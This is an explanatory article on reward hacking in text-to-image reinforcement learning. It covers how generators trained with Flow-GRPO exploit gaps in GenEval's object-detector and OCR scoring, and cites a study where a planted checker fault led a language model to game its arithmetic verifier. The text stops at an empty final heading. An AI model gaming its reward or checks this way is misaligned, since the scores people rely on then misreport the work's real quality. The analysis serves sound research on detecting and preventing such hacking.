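# How text-to-image models exploit object-detector and OCR rewards

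## How an image generator is trained on scores from a detector or a text reader

Text-to-image models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description. They first learn from large collections of captioned images, but after this training they are still unreliable on precise requests. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for three red circles to the left of two blue squares. Given this prompt, a generator will often draw the wrong counts, colours or positions. Developers now try to correct such faults with reinforcement learning. The generator makes several images for one prompt, a program scores each of them, and an update to the network makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring program uses an object detector for prompts about objects and optical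 character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, for prompts about lettering.

These scores are cheap to produce and don't require a person to look at the images. But they only approximate what a person wants from an image, so a generator can learn to raise its score in ways that don't help that person. Researchers call this reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the generator being trained is the *policy*, and a program that scores its images by explicit rules is a *verifier*.

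### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that researchers often use for these experiments, is a flow-matching model. It starts from random noise and turns it into an image in a series of small steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the current values should move, and the sampler follows it. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes how the network learns to do this through ordinary regression. Training mixes a real image with a sample of noise in a random proportion, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two from the mixture.

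The same starting noise and the same prompt always give the same image. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of steps that led to good scores and lowers the probability of steps that led to bad ones, but a deterministic step has no such probability to adjust. Flow-GRPO, a training method from 2025, therefore adds a little fresh noise at every step and corrects the velocity to compensate, so that in principle the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step becomes a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network sets, and the training program can compute how likely that draw was.

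The detector or text reader scores only the finished image. Training then applies that score to every step that produced the image, whether or not the step had anything to do with a missing cup or a misspelt word.

### What the two tools return

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a box (the coordinates of a rectangle), a class from a fixed vocabulary, such as "dog" or "bench", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A short rule then compares the list with the prompt. The most common rule comes from GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. *DualHeads* (2026), a paper on fast image generators, describes a typical setup. The detector Mask2Former finds the objects, and the rule keeps those with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 when the prompt is about counting. A second network, CLIP, which matches images with words,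 identifies the colours. The rule compares the centres of the boxes to determine whether one object is left of another.

An OCR system also returns a list of text segments, each with a confidence score. *DualHeads* uses PaddleOCR and joins all segments with positive confidence into one string, in the order PaddleOCR returns them. It then scores the string by its edit distance from the requested words, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

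In both cases, the scoring rule uses only the list of what the detector or text reader reports, not the picture itself. The lighting, the texture of the fur and the number of fingers on a hand holding a sign affect the score only if they change that list. Much of the information about the tool's confidence is also lost. On an ordinary prompt that doesn't involve counting, a dog detected at confidence 0.35 counts the same as one detected at 0.95.

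### In what sense the reward is verifiable

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in language-model training, traces the term "verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, a training recipe for language models. In Tülu 3, a program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with an answer key, or runs generated code against a set of tests. The word "verifiable" distinguishes these rewards from those produced by a neural network trained to imitate human preferences. Image researchers borrowed the word for detector and OCR scores because these also come from an explicit rule and need no model of human preferences.

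A rule can check an answer to a mathematics problem directly, because the answer is already text. It still makes mistakes. For example, a checker that matches strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, although they are the same number. On mathematics, the mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers. An image, however, has to pass through a learned vision model before a rule has anything to compare. If that model misreads the image, even an exact rule that always gives the same verdict is checking a wrong reading.

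For this reason, not everyone calls these rewards "verifiable". *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards for visual generation, including detectors, as often "non-verifiable". Li and colleagues try to do without the vision model. Their verifiers are short Python functions that find patches of colour, measure their outlines and classify each patch as a circle, a square or a triangle. This limits the images to eight colours and three shapes on plain backgrounds. Nobody has written a comparable function for a dog, so when a prompt asks for one, the scoring rule can be verified but the vision model's reading of the image has to be trusted.

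### Comparing images within a group

The usual way to turn scores into updates is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy makes a group of $G$ images, and the verifier gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *advantage* of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the steps that produced the image more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. To keep any single update small, the method looks at the ratio between the new and the old probability of each step and clips it to a narrow band around 1, so that a step earns no further credit once the ratio has left the band in the rewarded direction.

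Suppose seven of the eight images in a group score 1.0 and one scores 0.75. The mean is 0.969 and the standard deviation is 0.083, so each of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the odd one gets −2.65. These values do not depend on the size of the gap, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. If the odd image had scored 0.99, the advantages would be the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some implementations add to the denominator. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage": when the scores in a group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. The paper's evidence comes from learned preference models, which tend to give similar images nearly the same score. Detector scores change in larger steps, and a gap of 0.25 may well reflect a real mistake in the picture. It may also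 mean that the detector missed a clearly visible cup, in which case the strongest push in the group is against a correct image.

When all eight images score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a faultless verifier. The seven images above likewise share one advantage, whether they are sharp or smeared, because the formula uses only each image's score.

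### What a KL penalty prevents, and what it costs

The standard safeguard is a KL penalty. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\tilde R$ is the training score, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a known result about the best solution of this problem. For any two images,

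$$o^* = o_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here $o_{\text{ref}}$ is the odds of the first image against the second in the original model, $o^*$ is the corresponding odds in the best solution, and $\Delta$ is the first image's training score minus the second's.

Two images with equal scores therefore keep the relative odds they had in the original model. This matters a lot for detector and OCR rewards, where ties are frequent. Without the penalty, any mixture of top-scoring images is optimal, even if the images are ugly or all alike. The penalty makes the model favor the tied images that the original model, which learned from real pictures, was more likely to produce.

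The protection weakens once the worse image scores higher. Suppose the original model produces a clean shop sign 100 times as often as a smeared one, but the smeared sign scores 0.25 higher because the text reader misreads the clean one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the score multiplies the odds of the smeared sign by about 12, and the clean sign remains about eight times as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is about 148, and the smeared sign becomes the more likely of the two. A large enough gain in score therefore outweighs the penalty for departing from the original model. The formula has no term for whether the departure improved the images, so it penalizes a policy that has learned to count to four in the same way as one that has learned to fool the detector.

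He and colleagues object to the penalty mainly because it slows learning and keeps the policy away from images that the original model rarely made. It does this by constantly pulling the policy towards the original model, which training is supposed to improve on. They instead apply the penalty only to the images, about 10% of each batch, whose training score ranks far above their rank under two other reward models. They report that this is enough to prevent hacking in their experiments.

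Nobody can directly compute the KL divergence between two distributions over finished images, so in practice the code penalizes the squared difference between the new network's velocities and the old network's. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that this constrains the path from noise to image and affects the resulting set of images only indirectly. They added a term that acts on the set itself. At a GenEval score of 0.95, one version of their method gave 9% more diversity than a baseline with the ordinary penalty and took 7% more training time. So a model trained with the ordinary KL penalty can lose more diversity than it needs to in reaching a high score.

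### Reward hacking, and what to keep apart from it

He and colleagues define the central term formally. Let $R$ be the true reward, meaning what people actually want, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average true reward of policy $\pi$. The training score $\tilde R$ is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \text{ that maximises } J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

In words, some policy achieves the best possible training score but produces worse images than the model did before training. This definition is strict because it requires the images to get worse. A looser one, which suits the image experiments better, also counts a policy that raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. Showing hacking under either definition requires both the *proxy score* that training pushes up and a *gold score* from a separate source, such as human raters or a *held-out judge*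 (an evaluator not used in training). The proxy score alone isn't enough because it can rise whether training is succeeding or the model is hacking the reward.

Under the one name, several different things can go wrong with a detector or OCR reward, and they call for different remedies.

The verifier may accept a wrong image. For example, when the prompt is for four cups and the picture shows three cups and a cup-like smear, the detector may return four boxes. The harm depends on whether such errors follow a pattern. In Gupta and Joshi's simple model of pass-or-fail verdicts, a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, purely at random. The average score of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, the difference is 0.7, so learning slows but keeps its direction.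 If errors instead follow some property of the image, the policy can learn to produce that property. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers planted such faults in a checker for a language model solving arithmetic problems. When the word "python" triggered a false acceptance, the share of truly correct answers fell to 0.6%, from 85.6% without the fault. A fault that fired only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the trigger brought too little reward. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs. Gupta and Joshi suspect that these rates understate the errors a policy will find once it trains against the checker, though no one has measured this directly.

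Training may reduce the quality or variety of images even when they are correct. A picture may contain the four cups in the prompt but look flat, or every picture for that prompt may look the same. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts, such as distorted objects or duplicated limbs. A reward based on the detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46 and scored the flawed one higher in 13. A more accurate detector would not necessarily do better, because the scoring rule mostly doesn't cover these flaws. The pixel-based verifiers of Li and colleagues are a useful test of this because they contain no vision model that could be fooled. Human raters preferred the model trained on them to the original in 71.6% of comparisons on ordinary prompts, but for one such prompt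 it drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, and two of the automatic measures of visual appeal fell slightly. Variety is even harder to protect by scoring, because the verifier judges images one at a time and gives eight copies of a correct picture the same average score as eight different correct pictures.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language models scored against a written list of criteria, and similarly separates the judge's failures in applying the list from gaps in the list itself. It finds that a stronger judge does not stop hacking when the list omits important faults.

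Finally, a skill may not carry over to new prompts. The policy may draw four cups on a table correctly, but only when the prompt resembles those it was trained on. This is reward hacking only in a loose sense, since the images for those prompts are correct. The error is in reading the score as a measure of counting in general. Li and colleagues tested transfer in both directions. They trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from GenEval 2, a successor benchmark that names real objects, and its GenEval 2 score rose from 0.237 to 0.454. On their own tasks with coloured shapes, which also test counts and positions, its accuracy rose only from 2.8% to 3.9%. A copy trained on easy versions of the shape tasks reached 28.3% there and also improved on GenEval's real objects, from 0.616 to 0.729. The shape tasks are much harder, because a single error anywhere in the scene fails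 the whole image, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. Still, the first copy nearly doubled its GenEval 2 score while barely improving on the shape tasks.

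## What the GenEval checker tests, and what it leaves untested

GenEval began as a benchmark for comparing finished models. In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) wanted a substitute for human raters that would also identify the mistake in an image. The usual automatic measures at the time scored how well an image matched its caption with a single number, and a low score could mean a missing object, a wrong count or swapped colours. Human raters can tell these errors apart, but they are expensive. The paper's human study cost $3,600 for 1,200 images.

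### From a prompt to a verdict

A script generates GenEval's prompts by filling fixed templates with random words. The objects come from the 80 classes of MS COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that most object detectors are trained on. The script generates 100 prompts for each of six tasks and deletes the duplicates, which leaves 553.

| Task | Prompts | Example | What an image needs in order to pass |
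|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | at least one bench |
| Two object | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | at least one of each |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four giraffes | exactly four giraffes |
| Colors | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | a bicycle that CLIP classifies as red |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog left of a bench | a dog whose box centre lies far enough to the left of the bench's |
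| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a blue book | both objects, each in its own colour |

These prompts cover a small range. Counting prompts use only the numbers two, three and four, so with 80 object classes only 240 are possible, and the benchmark contains a third of them. *GenEval*, the benchmark's code repository (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt), includes the script that generates the prompts, and anyone can run it with a new random seed to get more of the same kind. Other researchers later used it to generate training prompts.

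The model under test makes four images for each prompt, 2,212 in all. For each object, Mask2Former returns a box, a confidence score and a mask, which is the set of pixels belonging to the object. Ghosh and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from the usual 0.3 to 0.9 for counting because the detector tended to return too many low-confidence boxes when an image held several objects of one type. They chose this value by comparing the checker's results with human answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The higher threshold raised kappa on the counting task from 0.37 to 0.65.

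The position test requires a minimum distance between the two box centres. Object B is to the right of object A if

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

where $x$ is the horizontal coordinate of a box's centre and $w$ its width. The other three directions work the same way. The added term excludes objects that the model has merged or drawn on top of each other, because annotators did not see such objects as left or right of one another. Here too, the factor of 0.1 is the value that agreed best with the annotators. It is a small margin. If a dog and a bench are each 200 pixels wide, their centres need to be just over 40 pixels apart, so the dog can pass as "right of" the bench while covering nearly 80% of the bench's width.

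The checker tests an object's colour by cropping the image to the object's box, painting everything outside its mask grey, and using CLIP to classify the object as one of ten colours. Cropping and masking matter most when a prompt names two coloured objects, because the second object's colour can otherwise cause CLIP to misclassify the first. On attribute binding, the checker's agreement with the annotators (kappa) rose from 0.01 with the whole image to 0.49 with cropping and masking. The ten colours exclude grey because grey objects look too much like black or white ones.

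An image passes only if every element of the prompt is right. The benchmark averages the verdicts within each task and then averages the six task scores. The best model in the 2023 comparison, IF-XL, scored 0.61 overall. It passed on 97% of single-object images, but on only 35% of attribute-binding images and 13% of position images. The checker also records a reason for each failure, such as a missing object or a wrong count, but the reason does not affect the score.

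### The graded reward for training

A pass-or-fail verdict is a weak training signal on hard prompts, because often every image in a group fails. In the 2023 comparison, 7% of the position images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model, passed. If each image had an independent 7% chance of passing, every image would fail in 56% of groups of eight.

Flow-GRPO therefore trains on a graded version of the verdict, the GenEval reward. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, proposed a different way of adding noise during training and reused Flow-GRPO's rewards to test it. They give the counting rule as

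$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects in the generated image, as the detector counts them, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. For "a photo of four giraffes", the two scorings compare as follows.

| Giraffes detected | GenEval score | GenEval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

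When the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with five gets the same reward as an image with three, and images with none or eight both get 0. The formula as written has no lower limit, so nine giraffes would score −0.25. Being off by one giraffe lowers the reward by 0.25 when the prompt asks for four, but by 0.5 when it asks for two.

With partial credit, training can reinforce wrong images. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and, in a group of eight images, four show three giraffes, three show two and one shows one. Under the pass-or-fail verdict, all eight score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Under the graded reward, the mean is 0.59 and each image with three giraffes gets an advantage of about +0.9, so training makes it more likely. This is mostly desirable, since three giraffes are closer to four than two are. But a false detection can also raise an image's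 reward long before any image passes. If the detector mistakes a smear for a third giraffe in an image that has two, that image's score moves from below the group's average to above it.

Wang and Yu describe a two-part reward for position and colour. An image earns part of the reward if the object count is correct, and the rest if the position or colour is also correct. yifan123's *reward-server*, the released program that computes this reward for Flow-GRPO, includes a sample output for a prompt with two coloured objects. The image has a graded score of 0.75 and a strict reward of 0. The graded score would be 0.75 if the two objects and two colours counted equally and one colour was wrong.

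The benchmark and the training reward may treat extra objects differently. Outside the counting task, Ghosh and colleagues set no upper limit on the number of objects, so an image with three books and two laptops passes for their example prompt, "a photo of a book and a laptop". The data stored with such prompts gives a count of 1 for each object, which the checker treats as a minimum. Wang and Yu's condition that the count be "correct" could mean the same minimum or exactly one.

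If the count is a minimum, drawing an extra object during training gives the detector another chance to find one. Suppose the detector finds each dog independently with probability 0.8. It then finds at least one of two dogs with probability 0.96, so a policy gains by drawing an extra dog. If the count has to be exact, the extra dog lowers the reward. The successor benchmark, Facebook Research's *GenEval 2*, checks the word "a" separately, in case the model drew more than one of the object.

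### What a passing image can still get wrong

GenEval's rules allow several faults that a person would notice at once. For most of these faults, the only evidence is the rules themselves, which don't show that trained models produce them.

An object only has to be recognisable to pass the detector, which is a lower standard than being well formed. A giraffe with five legs still looks more like a giraffe than like any of the other 79 classes, so it probably passes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that the checker can count the people in an image but not the fingers on their hands. Their annotators rated the realism of each object on a three-point scale, with instructions to look at shape and form, but the GenEval score does not measure realism. A Grounding DINO reward scored most of Hong and colleagues' image pairs as ties, which is direct evidence of the same weakness in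 another detector.

Another visible defect is grain. Wang and Yu show that Flow-GRPO adds more noise at each step than its correction accounts for, and that the error grows when the sampler takes few steps. As a result, the images that the verifier scores during training are visibly noisy. When Wang and Yu removed the excess noise and trained on several rewards, both human-preference and detection-based rewards rose faster. The human-preference rewards also ended higher, while the detection-based rewards ended at a similar level. The grain seems to have slowed learning from the detector without limiting the score that the policy could reach, as one would expect if the detector can recognise objects through it.

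The counting task can miss partly formed extra objects because it ignores detections with a confidence below 0.9. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with four clear giraffes and a partial fifth detected at 0.85 passes. The counting rule also applies only to the class in the prompt, so an image of four giraffes and two zebras passes. The other tasks use a lower threshold of 0.3, so a vague dog-like shape can count as the dog.

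The checker doesn't compare the sizes of objects, so it doesn't penalize a toothbrush as long as a bench. It determines position from coordinates in the picture and ignores depth. A car far down a road appears high in the frame, so it passes as "above" a dog in the foreground even though both are on the same ground. Every prompt specifies "a photo", but the checker doesn't test whether the image looks like one.

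The colour test also has gaps. Because the mask removes the background, a red bicycle passes even if red has spilled onto the wall behind it. CLIP must assign one of the ten colours, so a turquoise bicycle will pass as green or blue, whichever it resembles more. A bicycle is probably most likely to pass as red if its tyres and saddle are red too.

Wrongly rejected images may influence a policy as much as wrongly accepted ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe three kinds of image that cause errors. When an object has holes, the mask may include what is visible through them, which can make the colour test give the wrong result. When several objects of one type overlap, the detector may merge their boxes. The detector can also fail on clip art and other simple drawings because they differ too much from the photographs it was trained on. These errors lower a model's benchmark score somewhat, but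 in training they also reward the policy for avoiding the images that cause them. If images of four giraffes huddled together often fail and images of four giraffes in a row nearly always pass, the policy will learn to draw giraffes in a row.

Training against the GenEval checker would probably favour solid objects set well apart on a plain background, where detection boxes don't merge and no background shows through the objects. Each of these images may be correct, but the score would not reflect the loss to someone who wanted a crowded table or an overlapping herd.

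### How often people agreed with the checker

The main evidence that the checker can substitute for human judgement is a study that Ghosh and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They took 400 images from each of three sources: Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL, and a search for matching images in LAION-5B, a large collection of web images. Five people annotated each image, giving 6,000 annotations in total. The annotators listed the objects they could see, counted those named in the prompt, reported their colours and relative positions, and rated how well the image fitted the prompt.

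The checker agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 of the 1,200 images where all five annotators agreed, the checker matched them 91% of the time and contradicted them on about 77 images.

The checker agreed with the annotators 95% of the time on single objects and between 80% and 82% of the time on each of the other five tasks. It matched them slightly more often than they matched one another on position (82% against 80%), but less often on counting (82% against 90%).

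Raw agreement makes a checker look better than it is when most images should get the same verdict. Almost every image in the single-object task was correct, so a program that passed everything would also have agreed with the annotators nearly all the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0 on that task despite the 95% agreement. CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its caption, reached 80% agreement overall after Ghosh and colleagues tuned a pass mark for each task. GenEval's overall agreement was only three points higher, and that lead came from the harder tasks.

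The paper also suggests that the checker failed correct images more often than it passed wrong ones. Annotators gave higher scores than the checker for all three sources: 0.42 against 0.35 for the web images, 0.57 against 0.50 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.72 against 0.61 for IF-XL. The comparison is rough, because the annotators saw images for only 100 of the prompts. If the gap of about 8 points is about right, the total disagreement of 17 points was made up of roughly 12 or 13 points of wrong rejections and 4 of wrong acceptances, and about one passing image in twelve would have been wrong. The mathematics checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey err in the same direction.

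That level of error was reasonable for choosing between models in 2023. The study is less informative about later generators, for which the checker's agreement with human judges has fallen, and it includes no images from a model trained to pass the checker.

### From ordinary images to selected ones

A small constructed example shows why the 83% does not carry over to such a model. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images for "a photo of four giraffes", and that they fall into these groups:

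| Images | Number | Passed by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Four giraffes, standing apart | 470 | 470 |
| Four giraffes, overlapping | 130 | 0 |
| Three giraffes and a giraffe-like smear | 40 | 40 |
| Other wrong images | 360 | 0 |

The checker's verdict matches a careful human's on 830 of the 1,000 images (83%). Of the 510 images that pass, 40 (about 8%) should have failed.

Now suppose training rewards the images that pass. The 600 correct images have an average score of 0.78, because the checker rejects those with overlapping giraffes, while the smeared images average 1. A policy can therefore reach a perfect score by always drawing four giraffes that stand apart, which is correct, or by always drawing three giraffes and a smear, which is wrong. A human study of the original 1,000 images would show 83% agreement in both cases, because it measured a mixture of images that neither policy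 still produces.

The outcome depends on factors that an agreement study does not measure, such as how easily the network learns each kind of picture. Among the images that pass, correct ones initially outnumber smeared ones by about 12 to 1. A KL penalty helps preserve this advantage, but only to a limited extent.

Agreement can also be misleading without any training, if few images pass. Suppose that for a harder prompt the checker passes 10 correct images and 20 wrong ones out of 1,000, and rightly fails the rest. Agreement is 98%, yet two thirds of the passing images are wrong. On the position task in 2023, the checker passed only 3%, 7% and 13% of images from the three sources, or about 8% on average, and it disagreed with the annotators about 18% of the time. These figures alone are compatible with every passing image being wrong, although nothing in the paper suggests that the checker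 was anywhere near that bad.

The same problem affects the thresholds. Ghosh and colleagues chose 0.9 for counting and 0.1 for position. To test these choices, they set the thresholds on part of the annotated images and measured agreement on the rest, where it stayed at about 82%. This guards against thresholds that suit only a few images, but all the images came from the same three sources. The 0.9 threshold works on them because the detector's spurious boxes mostly had low confidence. Training can change this, because a drawing habit that raises a spurious box above 0.9 can earn reward when an image has one giraffe too few.

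Once training succeeds, nearly every image passes the checker. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. The checker then fails too few images to reveal much about the remaining faults, and most of the wrong images may be among those it passes. Researchers would need new human judgements of the trained model's images to estimate how many wrong images pass.

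## Flow-GRPO trained on the GenEval reward, with and without a KL penalty

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward, once with a KL penalty and once without. Both models scored 0.95, but the one trained without the penalty produced much worse images. Later work on these rewards has largely followed this experiment. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys the methods and applications that have grown out of Flow-GRPO.

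### The set-up and the gains

Reinforcement learning needs many images, and a flow-matching model usually takes about 50 steps to make one. Liu and colleagues found that 10 steps per image were enough for training, even though the finished model uses 40. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) reuses their main settings and lists them, including groups of 24 images at 512-pixel resolution. One group therefore takes 240 sampling steps instead of the 960 it would take at 40 steps per image. The detector also scores rougher images during training than in the final test.

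The training prompts came from GenEval's own script. Liu and colleagues mixed the tasks in the ratio 7:5:3:1:1:0, based on how badly the original model did on each.

| Task | Share of training prompts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Colors | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two object | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
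| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Overall | | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The position task accounts for about two fifths of the total gain, and position, counting and attribute binding together account for just over four fifths. GenEval weights all tasks equally, so training on the weakest ones raises the overall score fastest. The two-object task improved a lot even though few training prompts came from it, probably because position and attribute-binding prompts also name two objects. Attribute binding remained the weakest task, but some of its failures may be checker errors, since the checker disagreed with human annotators on roughly one in five attribute-binding images.

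The trained model also scored higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's image generator at the time, on GenEval. This is weak evidence of general ability, because Liu and colleagues had trained their model on a graded version of the same test.

### The same score and different images

To measure training's other effects on the images, Liu and colleagues used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts from researchers at Google that is far more varied than GenEval's. They scored the resulting images with several learned models that were not used in this training. One of them, DeQA, predicts how people would rate an image's technical quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and is sensitive to faults such as blur, noise and damaged texture. Another, ImageReward, was trained on human comparisons between images, and its score reflects both how well an image fits the prompt and how it looks.

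| Model | GenEval score | DeQA on DrawBench | ImageReward on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

DeQA, whose scale spans four points, fell by 1.30 without the KL penalty and by 0.06 with it. ImageReward halved without the penalty and rose with it. The rise probably reflects a real gain in following prompts, since DrawBench includes prompts about counts, colours and positions. The model trained without the penalty presumably learned much the same skills, but the damage to its images outweighed the gain.

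Liu and colleagues' sample images lose quality when the penalty is removed under the GenEval reward. Other groups that trained with Flow-GRPO describe the damage in more detail. *GDRO* (2026), a paper on a competing training method, reports that Flow-GRPO's images had lost nearly all their detail and become "almost flat drawings" by the time the GenEval score reached 0.89. *GRPO-Guard* (2026) examines the finished image that a model trained without the penalty predicts at each step. In the early steps, which settle the layout, the predictions show the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, with almost nothing around them. In the late steps, the model no longer refines fine detail, and noise remains in the final picture.

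The problem also occurs with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement-learning method. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) applies a KL penalty of varying strength to DiffusionNFT. In its GenEval experiments, fewer images had white backgrounds with the penalty, and the score stayed high.

The GenEval checker's rules would lead one to expect plain backgrounds and missing surroundings. The flat drawings are more surprising, because Ghosh and colleagues found that the detector can fail on clip art. The policy presumably learned to produce flat drawings that the detector recognises, since others would have scored badly.

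The damage also depends on the reward. When Wang and Yu trained on learned models of human preference, the images often became too detailed, which a general tendency of reinforcement learning to simplify pictures would not explain.

### Why the reward cannot tell the two models apart

An image that passes GenEval gets the full graded reward of 1. If 95% of a model's images pass, its average reward must be between 0.95 and 1, ignoring the occasional image with more than twice as many objects as the prompt requested. The two models' average rewards on GenEval's prompts can therefore differ by at most 0.05. Any difference comes from the failed images, for example from whether a wrong count was off by one or by two, and not from how sharp the passing images are.

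Comparing images within a group doesn't help preserve detail. If 12 of the 24 images are detailed, 12 are flat and all are correct, their scores tie, so the comparison doesn't favor the detailed ones. If all 24 images later come out flat, the group has no detailed image to compare them with.

This explains why the reward doesn't protect quality, but not why quality fell so far. If the reward were unrelated to quality, quality might only drift a little. One likely reason is that simple images pass more often. If detailed images passed 90% of the time and flat ones 98%, the flat images would have a higher average advantage, and training would favour them even though flatness isn't part of the scoring rule. Another is that the network uses the same weights to place a dog and to draw its fur. An update that improves the placement can damage the fur, and the reward won't fall until the detector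 stops recognising the dog. The comparison between the two runs doesn't separate these causes. *GRPO-Guard* attributes the decline to a fault in how Flow-GRPO limits the size of its updates, which would make either problem worse.

When all the scores in a group are equal, only the KL penalty acts on the policy. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions* (2025) reports that the spread of rewards within groups shrinks as the policy converges, so ties presumably become more common as training continues.

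When Flow-GRPO is trained on the GenEval reward with a KL penalty, everything the policy retains about image quality comes from the original model. The DeQA scores are consistent with this, since technical quality with the penalty stayed just below the original model's 4.07.

### How far "very little reward hacking" holds

Liu and colleagues state that "very little reward hacking" occurred in the model trained with the KL penalty, meaning that its scores rose without an appreciable loss of quality or diversity. The model trained without the penalty is a clear case of hacking. Its training score is nearly perfect, but if ImageReward fairly measures what people want, its images are worse than before training, and it nearly meets even the strict definition of hacking that He and colleagues give.

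The averages support the claim for the model with the penalty, but Liu and colleagues also list as a limitation that reward hacking can still occur for certain prompts. Both can be true because an average over 200 prompts can hide a severe failure on a few of them. DeQA fell by 0.06 on average with the penalty and by 1.30 without it. If scores had dropped by 1.30 on nine of the 200 prompts and stayed the same on the other 191, the average would have fallen by just under 0.06. More than nine prompts could have had that drop if quality rose slightly on the rest. *DenseGRPO* (2026), which extends Flow-GRPO by estimating a reward for every step, similarly reports that its own GenEval-trained model made clear gains in tasks such as counting, with an occasional decline in image quality.

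DrawBench also uses different prompts from those used in training, so it is a good test of whether damage has spread, but not of how bad the damage is on the kind of prompts used in training. Any habit that suits the detector should be strongest on those prompts, such as "a photo of four giraffes". A model could draw four identical giraffes on a bare field every time it is given that prompt and still do well on DrawBench's longer descriptions.

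Diversity is even harder to judge from these figures, because DeQA and ImageReward score one image at a time. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on PickScore, a learned model of human preference, without the penalty, it drew nearly the same image from different starting noise. Yet *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* lists its ImageReward on DrawBench as 1.24, nearly the same as the 1.28 with the penalty and well above the original model's 0.87. The DrawBench averages therefore can't show whether the GenEval-trained model with the penalty kept its variety. There is reason to doubt that it did, because Passaro and colleagues found that a model with the ordinary penalty can lose more diversity than it needs to at a GenEval score of 0.95.

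The margin may also be small. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* reports a Flow-GRPO model with a GenEval score of 0.967, a DeQA score of 3.86 and an ImageReward of 0.88. It scores slightly higher on GenEval than Liu and colleagues' model with the penalty, but keeps almost none of the improvement in ImageReward. These are single runs by different groups, so the cause could be a difference in settings rather than the extra training. The paper reports no sign of reward hacking in its images, but an inspection by eye could easily miss a drop of this size.

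### What the penalty costs

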